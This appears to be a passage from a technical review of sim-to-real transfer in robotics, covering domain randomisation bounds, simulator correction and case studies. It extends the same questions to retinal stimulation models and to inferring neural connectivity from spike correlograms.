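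*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies on a simulated humanoid that copies recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. Policies that could use recent experience to identify the conditions moved much like a policy trained for a single set of conditions. This suggests that a policy with memory can avoid much of the compromise that randomisation otherwise requires, at least when the test conditions come from the same simulator.

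### What theory can guarantee

Chen and colleagues generalise this example. They describe each simulated world as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The simulator is a set of $M$ such processes, one of which is the real world. Each training episode uses one process drawn at random, and the policy's input does not identify which. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible policy for these random draws, including the best use of memory. The gap here is the theorists' version, which compares the trained policy with the best possible policy for the real world.

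The proof begins by imagining a simple testing policy that loses at most $C$ reward in each of the $M$ worlds, compared with the best policy for that world. The policy trained by domain randomisation has the highest possible average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$. But its losses may all fall in one world, and that world may be the real one. Its gap is therefore at most

$$\text{Gap} \le M C.$$

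In the example with the reversed control, the testing policy loses at most one step and there are two worlds, so the bound is two steps.

The rest of the proof concerns how small $C$ can be. If the worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the testing policy can go there, rule out the wrong candidates and then act as well as possible. The gap then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the episode length $H$. If some worlds are nearly identical, the policy may never tell them apart, but confusing them also costs little at each step. In that case, Chen and colleagues prove that

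$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\right).$$

$D$ is an upper bound on the average time needed to get from any state to any other under a policy aimed at getting there. The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of $H$ while the total reward grows with $H$, the loss per step approaches zero as episodes get longer. A memoryless policy has no such guarantee. In the example, it loses at least half the steps in one of the two worlds, whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

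The guarantee is weak for episodes of ordinary length. With ten candidate worlds, and with $D$ and the unspecified constant both set to 1, the bound for 10,000 steps is about 10,700, which is more than the largest possible total reward of 10,000. For a million steps, it is about 127,000, or 13% of the maximum, but a robot that makes 50 decisions a second needs more than five hours to take that many steps. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every policy has a gap of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$, so better training could not remove the dependence on $\sqrt{H}$.

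The bound also requires that mistakes be reversible, which is what a finite $D$ means. Chen and colleagues construct a case without this condition in which the gap grows in proportion to $H$. Their example of a task that meets the condition is moving a mechanical arm, which can quickly return to an earlier position. A humanoid that tests the floor by stepping on it may fall and be unable to get up, so the condition excludes some tasks for which developers now use domain randomisation.

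The result also assumes finite sets of states and actions, whereas robots usually choose actions from a continuous range, such as any motor torque up to a limit. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization of a Cart-Pole System* (2026) states that every bound for domain randomisation its authors know of requires at least a finite action set. So although the theory explains why randomisation and memory work well together, an engineer cannot use it to predict how a particular robot will perform.

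### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose a robot without memory has to choose one walking speed. Each floor has a maximum safe speed. The robot earns a reward equal to its speed if it stays within that maximum, and nothing if it goes faster and falls.

If the simulated maximum varies evenly between 2.0 and 2.4 metres per second, the best choice is 2.0, which is safe on every simulated floor. If it varies between 0.4 and 2.4, the expected reward for a speed $v$ in that range is

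$$v\cdot\frac{2.4-v}{2.0},$$

which is highest at $v = 1.2$. On a real floor with a maximum of 2.2, both robots stay upright, but the one trained on the wide range walks 40% more slowly than the other. On a floor with a maximum of 1.5, the robot trained on the narrow range falls and the other does not.

On a floor with a maximum safe speed of 1.0 metres per second, the robot falls under both policies, even though the wide training range includes such floors. The policy that maximises average reward leads to falls on 40% of the simulated floors because the reward from going faster on the rest outweighs the loss from falling. A training range that includes real-world conditions therefore does not guarantee success in them. If each fall subtracts one unit of reward, the best speed drops to 0.7 metres per second and the robot still falls on 15% of the floors.

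Safety researchers object to this use of averages. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomisation as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Its alternative keeps the randomised simulators but makes training more pessimistic, and comes with a safety guarantee. Methods that prepare for the worst case are safer in principle but harder to scale up, and a very wide range of simulators makes them even more cautious.

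Developers report the same trade-off in practice. *FADA* warns that broad randomisation often makes a policy overly conservative instead of well suited to the robot that will use it. *ZEST* reports that too much variation could also make policies too aggressive, so its developers changed the masses of the robot's parts only slightly. Memory makes a wide range less of a handicap, since a robot that can feel its feet slip could start slowly and speed up on a good floor. It still needs time to work out how slippery the floor is, and a more varied simulator gives it more possibilities to tell apart.

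Wide ranges are a bigger problem when many parameters vary. For an infinite set of simulated worlds, Chen and colleagues' bound includes the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and the bound weakens as that probability falls. If a developer doubles the ranges of ten independent parameters, the probability of drawing values near the real ones falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Actual training need not become a thousand times worse, because many parameters hardly affect the task, but adding a range "just in case" still has a drawback, even if the range contains the true value.

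Introducing variation gradually can make training easier. *HuMBLE*, which aimed to make robots reproduce the style of human movements, found it best to start on flat ground and add rough terrain only after the midpoint of training. *Multi-Gait* raised the minimum delay in carrying out commands from two time steps to five as training progressed. A gradual start can make a wide range of variation learnable, but if the final range contains many irrelevant worlds, the finished policy still has to accommodate them.

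### Fitting the ranges to existing data

Data from the real robot can show which parameter values are plausible. Tiboni and colleagues distinguish online methods from offline ones. An online method alternates between training in simulation and trials on the robot, and uses each set of trials to adjust the distribution. This can correct errors that the current policy reveals, but it requires running partly trained policies on real hardware. An offline method uses existing recordings, perhaps from a person operating the robot, and needs no further trials before training.

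Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse the offline version. Their data consist of $N$ transitions, each with a state $s_i$, the action $a_i$ and the state $s_i'$ that followed. The method looks for the distribution of simulator parameters under which these transitions are most probable:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

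Here $P_\xi$ is the probability of the transition in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $p$ is a normal distribution whose mean and spread the method can adjust. Training then works as in ordinary domain randomisation, with $\hat p$ in place of the developer's guess. System identification, by comparison, usually estimates one best value for each parameter.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as data grows, the fitted mean approaches the true parameters and the spread approaches zero, so with unlimited data the method stops randomising. The proof again assumes that some setting of the simulator reproduces reality, and also that no other distribution would predict the same transitions. Whether the second assumption holds depends on what the recordings contain. If the robot with the possibly reversed control never pushed during the recordings, the recordings could not show which way the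 control works. For such incomplete data, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the estimate approaches the set of all distributions that explain the recordings equally well.

A better distribution also tightens the guarantee on performance. In Chen and colleagues' argument, the randomised policy has an average loss of at most $C$. If the fitted distribution assigns the real world probability $\alpha$, the loss there is at most $C/\alpha$, because a larger loss would by itself push the average above $C$. A uniform distribution over $M$ worlds has $\alpha = 1/M$, which gives the earlier bound of $MC$. With 100 candidate worlds, raising the real one's probability from 1% to 50% lowers the bound from $100C$ to $2C$.

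One version of the paper presents this as a bound on the gap that is up to $M$ times tighter than the bound for uniform randomisation, but the final version omits the comparison. The advantage appears only once there are enough data to put substantial probability on the real world. The theorems do not specify how many recordings that takes, and with too few, the fit can concentrate on the wrong values.

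To guard against this, Fickinger and colleagues modified the offline method DROPO by adding a reward for keeping the distribution wide. They compared the two versions on estimating four masses in a simulation of a robot arm lifting an object. The new version reduced the combined error of the four estimates from 6.19 to 1.44 kilograms with 20 recorded runs, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kilograms with 40. But the new version's error rose when it had more data, so chance may account for part of its advantage. The experiment also did not test whether a policy trained with the estimated masses would do better on a real arm.

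Fickinger and colleagues also consider what happens when no setting of the simulator is right. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real probabilities of the next state and those of the fitted simulator, on a scale from 0 to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their proof gives

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}} \le \text{Gap}_{\text{fitted}} + 2H^2\Delta.$$

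(The theorem has a 4 in place of the 2.) $\text{Gap}_{\text{fitted}}$ is how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy in the fitted simulator. $H$ is squared because an error at one step can change every later state, as with the imitation policies that Ross and Bagnell analysed. Over 100 steps, when the maximum reward is 100, a $\Delta$ of 0.001 can add at most 20 to the gap. At 0.005 the added term reaches 100, and the bound no longer rules out complete failure.

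This result applies to a slightly different kind of training, in which new parameters are drawn at every step instead of once per episode. That is equivalent to the result's assumption that the fitted simulator is a single world whose transition probabilities are averages over $\hat p$. In the example with the reversed control, the direction would change at random from one push to the next, so remembering the outcome of a test would be useless.

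## Which parts of a simulator have to be accurate

Domain randomisation and fitted ranges can vary only what the simulator contains. If a simulated motor responds instantly and the real one does not, varying masses or frictions will not add the missing delay. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of the real system to model closely. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes physical fidelity as including contact, friction, compliance (how far parts give under load), sensor noise, actuation delay and the motion of objects. A simulator can model one of these accurately and another poorly.

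### Four kinds of error

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. For tracing a fault, it is more useful to group actuation with dynamics, because both determine how the world responds to a command. It is also more useful to split system design into two problems, training on the wrong situations and rewarding the wrong outcome.

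| Kind of error | Symptom on the real machine | Diagnostic | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The robot overshoots, shakes or reacts late | Send identical commands to the simulator and the machine | Fit the parameters or learn a correction |
| Observation | The policy works with precise external tracking but not with the robot's own sensors | Measure the true state independently and compare real with simulated sensor readings | Model the real noise or use a sensor that is easier to simulate |
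| Range of situations | Failures cluster in particular scenes | Rebuild a failed scene in the simulator and repeat the action | Add similar scenes to training |
| Definition of success | The simulator's rule counts attempts as successes that people would call failures | Score the same real attempts by both standards | Reward outcomes that engineers can check on the machine |

Some errors in dynamics come from effects that simulators rarely model. For example, a battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot that accelerates hard may briefly have less torque than its simulated copy. Errors in observation often come from noise models that are too simple. Many simulators add Gaussian noise of constant strength, but a real depth camera is noisier at long range and loses data at the edges of objects. Even so, depth images usually transfer better than colour images, which are harder to render realistically.

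A simulator with accurate physics can still present the wrong range of situations. It may start each attempt with objects in exact positions and at preset speeds that no one could arrange in a laboratory. It may also leave out safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls that stop the real robot. The rewards that define success in simulation often depend on exact collision data that no real sensor provides.

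*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses a rebuilt scene to tell two of these errors apart. The robot predicts the result of each action, such as an object ending up inside a box. When a prediction is wrong, the robot reconstructs the scene in simulation and repeats the action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator was right and the prediction model lacked suitable training, so the robot generates similar scenes and trains on them. If the results differ, the cause is the sim-to-real gap, which may come from the physics, the controller or the robot's perception of the scene.

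### The replay test

Errors in a simulator's dynamics are hard to isolate while a policy is running, because the policy reacts to each deviation and changes its commands. A replay test avoids this by using recorded commands instead of a running policy. Engineers record the commands sent to the real machine and the motion that followed. They then set the simulator to the recorded starting state, send it the same commands at the same times, and compare the two motions.

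The pattern of the mismatch can help identify its cause. Suppose a joint turns at 5 radians per second and the simulator leaves out a 20-millisecond delay. The real joint will lag the simulated one by $5 \times 0.02 = 0.1$ radians, about 6 degrees. At a tenth of the speed, the lag is a tenth as large. A badly calibrated angle sensor would produce the same error at every speed, so replaying both slow and fast motions helps distinguish the two causes.

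The starting state of a replay is hard to match because small errors in the robot's position can greatly change the contact forces. Many simulators treat contact as slightly soft, so the force on a foot depends on how far it sinks into the floor. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that raising their simulated humanoid by 2 millimetres roughly halved the force from the floor, and a 2-degree tilt changed the turning force on the foot by about 45%. A replay that starts with such an error will not match the recording even if the motor model is perfect, and a correction fitted to it would compensate for the misplaced foot by wrongly changing the motor model.

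Fey and colleagues therefore trained a network in simulation to infer the foot's position from the robot's joint and motion sensors. The inferred position has to produce the right force in the simulator, but it need not match the foot's exact position in the room. They also kept each replay to 0.48 seconds, since small errors accumulate over longer runs.

### Fitting parameters and learning corrections

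System identification uses such recordings to choose the simulator's parameters. If $f_\theta(s,a)$ is the next state that the simulator computes from state $s$ and command $a$ with parameters $\theta$, a simple version minimises the total squared error over the recorded transitions:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big\|s_i' - f_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big\|^2.$$

Fitting a simulator's parameters to recorded motions works well when the simulator has the right structure and only its parameter values are wrong. *World Translation* (2026) points out that fitting cannot model phenomena outside that structure. If the simulator has no parameter for delay, for example, the fit may raise the friction instead, which makes the simulator match the recorded motions better but can make it less accurate on others.

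A residual model keeps the simulator and learns the error that remains. It can correct either the simulator's output or its input:

$$s' = f(s,a) + g(s,a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad s' = f\big(s,\;a + g(s,a)\big).$$

The first form, which corrects the state directly, can represent almost any error, but the corrected state may violate the laws of physics. The second changes the command, for example by weakening it to imitate a weak motor, and the simulator then computes the result, including any contact with the floor. This suits motor errors but cannot directly fix errors elsewhere, such as a wrong floor height. *ASAP* (2025), a study of agile humanoid movement, learned corrections to commands from the mismatch between real trajectories and their replays in simulation.

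The correction can also run at different rates. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) compares correcting the policy's target joint angles with correcting the motor torque. The torque correction runs at every simulation step instead of once per policy decision, so it can represent faster effects.

### ANYmal: a learned motor model

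ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Its rigid parts behave much like an ideal mechanical model, but its actuators are harder to model. Each of its 12 joints has a motor that acts through a spring, with several layers of software in between. An earlier analytical model of these actuators needed nearly a hundred parameters.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced this part of the simulator with a small neural network. The network predicts a joint's torque from the joint's velocity and its distance from the commanded angle, both now and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. To collect training data, they moved the robot's feet up and down at many frequencies while pushing the robot by hand. Less than four minutes of recording, at 400 measurements a second from 12 joints, produced more than a million examples.

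On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that delivers any commanded torque instantly. The researchers also trained policies with the ideal motor model and with an analytical model they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a step on the real robot without falling, and the limbs shook violently, probably because the models did not represent the delays properly. The policy trained with the learned motor model reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, where it was 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record.

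The rest of the simulator was much less exact. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to 20% in the properties of the robot's rigid parts, so they randomised masses and positions. The policies kept working even after someone fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. Together with the failure of the ideal motor, this shows that the policies could tolerate large errors in some features but not in the motors' response.

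The complete system does not qualify as zero-shot transfer under the strict definition, because the motor model was trained on data from the real robot, even though the policy was not. Hardware tests also influenced a second policy, which gets ANYmal back up after a fall. That policy worked on the first attempt, and the researchers then relaxed its joint speed limits to reach a 100% success rate.

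### Swift: corrections from real flights

Swift is a racing drone that uses only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, began with a detailed flight simulator but needed to correct both its dynamics and its observations. They flew a simulation-trained policy around the real track while external cameras measured the drone's exact position. They found the perception errors by comparing these measurements with the drone's own estimates, and the dynamics errors by comparing the real motion with the simulated motion.

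The two kinds of error needed different models. The drone's position estimates were wrong by varying amounts even in similar circumstances, so the team used Gaussian processes, which predict a spread of possible errors. The errors in dynamics were largely repeatable, so for those the team used nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts an error from the most similar recorded moments. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

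Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and flew the fastest race, beating the best human time by half a second. This was not zero-shot transfer, because the corrections came from the same drone on the same track. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the track looks different, for instance under different lighting. Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, which more accurate aerodynamics would not have prevented because Swift had no information about the opponent.

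### Contact-UAN: minutes of walking for running and jumping

The Unitree G1, like many humanoid robots, has no reliable torque sensors, so Fey and colleagues could not train a motor model on measured torques as Hwangbo's team had done. Instead, they recorded 6.5 minutes of the robot walking, replayed the commands in simulation, and trained a network to adjust them until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. They then froze this network and trained new policies in the corrected simulator.

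The new policies ran, jumped and pulled with a specified force, although the recordings contained only walking. They used 20% less torque when running than policies trained in the uncorrected simulator, and their error in pulling force was about 43% lower. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the policy trained in the uncorrected simulator overheated the motors within seconds, while the new one ran at 3.13 metres per second.

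However, the policies from the uncorrected simulator also trained with extra randomisation of the robot's properties, which can make movement less efficient. Some of the torque saving may therefore come from training with less randomisation rather than from the correction. Replaying recorded running in both simulators is a more direct check. In that test, the correction reduced the mismatch in total torque by 69%, but the total is summed over all joints and time points, so too much torque in one place can cancel too little in another.

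The transfer was zero-shot for the new tasks but not for the robot. The engineers collected only six and a half minutes of data and did not have to collect more for each task.

### Why optimisation makes errors worse

Reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's flaws, and a longer search makes this more likely. Suppose every gait would move a robot at 1 metre per second in reality, but the simulator's estimate of each gait's speed has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the same simulator, the best of ten gaits will appear to reach about 1.15 metres per second on average, the best of a thousand 1.32 and the best of a million 1.49, because a longer search finds larger errors.

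Some gaits really are better than others, so part of the improvement a search finds in simulation is real. But reinforcement learning moves step by step towards higher reward, so if an unrealistic simulated motor makes harder pushes score better, training will keep making them harder.

The jumping experiment fits this explanation, because the uncorrected simulator was accurate enough for copying a jump but not for maximising its height. Fey and colleagues first trained policies to copy a reference jump, and both the corrected and uncorrected versions worked on the robot. When they trained both further for height alone, the corrected policy jumped higher and landed stably, while the uncorrected one failed on landing.

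A good replay result before training is therefore not enough, because training can move the policy towards motions outside the recordings. The error of ANYmal's motor network rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres on movements produced by the trained policies. The ideal motor model's error rose even more, from 3.55 to 5.74, so these movements were probably harder to predict in general, and the increase doesn't prove that the policies exploited the network's errors. Either way, engineers should repeat the replay test with the finished policy's own movements. The last step of the procedure that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend is to adjust the simulator after real trials and train again.

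### A simpler simulator that transferred better

More detail in a simulator does not always help. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide a four-legged robot through unfamiliar buildings to a given point. Once a second, the policy used a depth image to set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. The detailed simulators converted these commands into leg torques and computed the physics 240 times a second. The simple simulator moved the robot directly to where the command would take it, unless the robot would hit something.

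The researchers tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby that was not used in training. Each row of the table covers 15 real runs, from three separately trained networks on five routes. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
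| Habitat with leg physics | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson with leg physics | 20% | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat without leg physics | 93% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Habitat without leg physics, with measured noise | 80% | 100% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

One explanation is that the simulation runs faster without leg physics. A policy trained that way gathered about 500 million steps of experience in three days, compared with 50 million in seven days for a policy trained with leg physics. In tests on another robot, the policy with more experience did 12 percentage points better even in the detailed simulation.

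The detailed policies also depended on the particular simulator. One trained in Habitat succeeded in 50% of attempts there but in 22% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The simple simulator had both advantages, so the real-robot trials cannot show how much each contributed.

The simple simulator also left out only details that were irrelevant to the policy's decisions. Spot's built-in controller turns a requested speed into leg movements, so it is fairly accurate to model the robot as moving roughly as commanded. The detailed simulators included more physics but used a different controller, one that could become unstable at high speeds, and the policies trained in them learned to move slowly.

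Making the simulated robot respond more realistically to the policy's commands did help. Truong and colleagues measured 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds and added similar noise to the simple simulator. Policies trained with this noise took more direct routes, raising their path efficiency score from about 83% to 89%. Because the noise was based on data from the target robot, only the policies trained without it were zero-shot by the strict definition.

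The result is consistent with the ANYmal study because Hwangbo's policies had to control the joints themselves, while Spot handled joint control for the navigation policies. Truong and colleagues agree that walking controllers and dexterous manipulation need detailed simulation.

### Predicting how retinal cells respond to stimulation

A retinal implant has to make chosen cells fire by passing current through several electrodes at once, and there are too many combinations to test on each patient. In *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation*, Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues (2026) similarly tested whether a simulated copy of each cell could predict its response to the current.

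They worked with isolated macaque retina on a 512-electrode array. For each cell, they fitted a model made of compartments with ion channels, adjusting its shape, position and channel densities. They fitted it to the average voltage pattern that the cell's spikes produced across the array and to the current at which a single electrode made the cell fire half the time.

The test used currents on three electrodes at once, which the fitting data did not include. The researchers tested each of 37 cells with 8,000 or 9,261 combinations of currents, repeating each combination about 19 times. They counted a combination as causing a spike if the cell fired in more than half of the repeats. This took about three hours per cell, while the single-electrode tests took about 90 minutes for the whole array, which covers many cells.

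For comparison, they trained a neural network on the three-electrode responses of 27 cells, used three more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining seven. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the cells. The network received similar voltage features, as well as the single-electrode thresholds of the test cells. Two simple rules served as further baselines. One predicts a spike if any electrode exceeds its own threshold, and the other adds up the currents, each as a fraction of its electrode's threshold. Balanced accuracy in the table gives equal weight to combinations of currents that cause a spike and those that do not.

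| Predictor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Missed spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biophysical model, best choice of features | 0.906 | 0.893 | 13.5% |
| Biophysical model, all features | 0.895 | 0.886 | 13.1% |
| Neural network | 0.859 | 0.833 | 22.8% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.858 | 0.812 | 30.2% |
| Added currents | 0.849 | 0.811 | 27.6% |

The headline figure of 0.906 is slightly optimistic because the researchers tried all 64 combinations of six kinds of fitting data and ranked them by accuracy on the same three-electrode responses that they report. The version fitted to all six kinds avoids this selection, and at 0.895 it still made about a quarter fewer errors than the network. The network scored 0.936 on the cells it had trained on, so it had learned their responses, but it generalized poorly to new cells, where it barely beat the simpler rule. Lotlikar and colleagues acknowledge that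 a better-tuned network with more data might narrow the gap with the fitted model.

The biophysical models were fitted to each cell's own recordings, so this is system identification, not zero-shot transfer. The stimulation data were important because the researchers could not beat existing data-driven rules using the voltage patterns alone, even when predicting single-electrode thresholds. This is probably because the share of current reaching the tissue varied from 0.3 to 0.85 between electrodes. The researchers used the measured thresholds to correct for this variation.

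The models predicted responses well even though they reproduced the recordings only moderately. Across cells, they explained 76% of the variation in the size of one peak of the spike, 41% in the speed at which spikes travelled and only 11% in spike duration. Lotlikar and colleagues explain that the response to these stimuli depends mainly on where the cell's axon lies relative to the electrodes, and that the size of the peaks reflects this position. Fitting only one kind of peak and the thresholds worked slightly better than fitting the timing as well.

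### What "accurate enough" means

Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be a policy's performance in simulation and reality. Suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy that training could produce. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in simulation and $\pi^*$ the best in reality, then

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)-\varepsilon \ge J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

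With an $\varepsilon$ of 5 percentage points, the chosen policy is at most 10 points worse than the best one. The condition has to hold for every policy, not just on average, because training may find the policy for which the simulator is least accurate.

The condition is stricter than necessary, though, because an error that changes every policy's score equally does not change which policy is best. The Spot policies trained with measured noise had a success rate 20 percentage points lower in simulation than in reality, but they were still the most efficient on the real robot. Similarly, a uniform error in tissue conductivity does little harm to a spike sorter.

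A practical check is to vary one feature of the simulator across the range of values consistent with real measurements and see whether the best action changes. If the best action changes, the feature is worth measuring, or at least randomising. Otherwise, more precision in that feature is unlikely to help. This check cannot reveal an effect that is missing from the simulator, so replay tests and real trials are still necessary.

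A finding about which parts of a simulator have to be accurate holds only for the task that the engineers checked. The retinal models were accurate enough for pulses lasting 150 microseconds, but Lotlikar and colleagues warn that pulses of varying width would make the cell's timing, which the models reproduce least accurately, important.

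## Inferring connections between neurons

Hwangbo's and Fey's teams corrected their robot simulators with recordings of both the commands and the resulting motion. A neuroscientist studying which neurons connect to each other has no such pairs, because an ordinary recording contains the spikes but not the synapses. Developers who train a network on simulated circuits therefore have two main options. They can vary the simulation widely enough to cover the real circuit, or they can use the unlabelled recordings during training. Two 2026 studies tested these options on real neurons.

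*Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* distinguishes structural connectivity, the physical presence of a synapse, from functional connectivity, a statistical dependence between two neurons' spikes. Spike times directly show only functional connectivity, so the methods below try to infer synapses from it.

### What a cross-correlogram shows

A cross-correlogram is a histogram of the delays between two neurons' spikes. For each spike of neuron A and each spike of neuron B within, say, 50 milliseconds of it, a program computes

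$$\Delta t = t_B - t_A$$

and adds one to the bin for that delay. If A excites B through a synapse, B fires slightly more often in the few milliseconds after A does, which produces a narrow peak just to the right of zero. An inhibitory synapse produces a dip there.

Longer recordings reveal weaker synapses. Suppose neuron A fires 10 times a second for ten minutes, for a total of 6,000 spikes, and neuron B fires 5 times a second. If they are unconnected, each one-millisecond bin will contain about $6{,}000 \times 0.005 = 30$ chance coincidences, give or take about 5. If one in fifty of A's spikes triggers an extra spike in B 2 to 4 milliseconds later, the 120 extra spikes raise three bins to about 70. A synapse a tenth as effective would add only 4 per bin, within the normal variation, but after 100 minutes it would add 40 to a background of 300 ± 17.

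A third neuron that drives both cells can also produce a peak if its signal reaches B a few milliseconds after it reaches A, so a peak does not prove that a synapse exists. Shared rhythms add broad waves, and sorters miss some overlapping spikes, which leaves a gap around zero that can hide the start of a synaptic peak.

### CoNNECT

*A convolutional neural network for estimating synaptic connectivity from spike trains* (Endo, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoNNECT, a program that treats the correlogram as a one-dimensional image made of 100 spike counts, one for each millisecond. Its convolutional network slides five filters, each 10 milliseconds long, along these counts. At each position, a filter multiplies the counts it covers by learned weights and adds the results, so a filter with positive weights in the middle and negative weights at the ends responds strongly to a narrow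 bump. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into two numbers, one for whether a connection exists and one for its strength.

Endo and colleagues trained CoNNECT on about 80,000 pairs of neurons from simulations of a 1,000-neuron network with adaptive thresholds. Spike sorting left gaps of up to 1.75 milliseconds in the real correlograms, so the researchers cut the central 4 milliseconds out of both real and simulated correlograms. This removed the mismatch without the need to simulate the gaps.

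The team that developed CoNNECT compared it with their earlier program, GLMCC, which fits each correlogram with a curve that has an explicit term for a synapse. CoNNECT did better on new data from the type of simulator it was trained on, but GLMCC did better on data from more detailed model neurons, the type the team had used to choose GLMCC's settings. The team had no true labels for recordings from monkey cortex, so they could only compare the connections estimated from the first half of each recording with those from the second. Many connections appeared in just one half, although the strong excitatory ones were fairly consistent.

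### Changing one setting at a time

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues (the team behind the spiking-neuron circuits described earlier, not the developers of DeepSIF) published a study of when and why such networks fail. Their network has about 600 adjustable parameters, compared with about 50,000 in CoNNECT, and reduces each correlogram to two numbers before making a decision. Both features make it easier to find out what the decision depends on.

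The team trained the network on simulated circuits in which 40 neurons feed one target neuron, keeping all settings fixed. In the test data, they changed one setting at a time: the background current into the target, the burstiness of the inputs, the balance of excitation and inhibition, or the strength of the synapses. They repeated each experiment with 50 random starts.

Networks trained on a single configuration often failed outside it. One trained with a background current of 150 was tested up to 180 but stayed accurate only up to 162. It also stayed accurate with synapses from 0.4 to 1.2 times the standard strength, but not up to the maximum of 2.0. No such network was accurate across the full range of excitation and inhibition. Training on circuits with more background current or more bursting often helped, but not for every kind of change.

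To find the cause, Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the network would classify a correlogram correctly, based on a few measurements of the correlogram's shape. Peak height, the largest count near the centre, was generally the most informative. The fragile networks depended on it heavily, while the robust ones also used how far the peak stood out from the rest of the correlogram. In a network trained on bursting inputs, the internal response rose with peak height, and the answers were consistently wrong once the height passed a certain level.

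Peak height is a poor guide to whether two neurons are connected because it includes chance coincidences. The connected pair in the example above had a peak of about 70. If both neurons fired twice as often and had no connection, every bin would contain about 120. A longer recording also raises all the counts.

The design of the small circuit may have led the networks to rely on the correlogram's overall height. The target neuron is in every connected pair and in no unconnected pair. If it fires at a different rate from its inputs, height alone is enough to separate the two classes, and a network can classify pairs without detecting a synaptic peak. This shortcut stops working when a new setting changes the target's firing rate.

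### Pooled training and the effect of firing rates

Sun and colleagues then trained a network, OmniConn, on pooled data from all the fixed configurations. It was almost perfectly accurate across all the single-setting changes. The pooled configurations covered most of each test range, so this mainly shows that the network can interpolate. OmniConn also had several times as many training examples as the narrow networks. But the narrow networks were already accurate on their own configurations, so the variety of OmniConn's training data probably explains more of the improvement than the quantity.

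Another remedy is to divide each correlogram by the size of its random fluctuations, so that the network's output depends less on the correlogram's absolute height. This made the narrow networks more robust but slightly reduced the accuracy of the pooled network. Height also carries information about a synapse, and a network trained on enough variety can apparently learn when to use it.

Another experiment varied the firing rate of the inputs during the recording. Four versions had the same average rate, 20 spikes a second, but increasing variation, from a constant rate to steps at 5, 15, 25 and 35 spikes a second. Networks trained on any one of these versions worked on the other three. A fifth version had steps at 5, 15, 30 and 45, which raised the average to 23.75. The accuracy of networks trained on the first four versions fell to about 50% on the fifth, no better than chance.

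Sun and colleagues conclude that the networks tolerate fluctuating activity but not large shifts in its overall level. A 19% increase in the average rate could cause such a collapse because chance coincidences depend on the product of two neurons' rates at each moment. If all the inputs follow the same steps, two unconnected inputs should have about 240 coincidences per bin over ten minutes at the constant rate, 315 in the most variable of the first four versions, and 476 in the fifth. The fifth version therefore produces correlograms far taller than any in the training data, and a network that relies on height should fail on them. Each network had trained on only one version, so the result does not show how a network trained on pooled data would do.

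In a harder test, the team simulated seven larger networks that differed in size, density and activity, and held one out of training. A classifier trained on just one of the other six was 71% to 94% accurate on the held-out network, depending on which one it was trained on. Training on four networks gave 93.7% accuracy, and training on all six gave 95.2%. The best single network was therefore almost as good for training as all six together, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be.

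The unseen network was not an especially difficult test. The classifier trained on four networks scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher on the unseen network than on held-out pairs from those four. The researchers also seem to have originally tuned the classifier's design on the unseen network.

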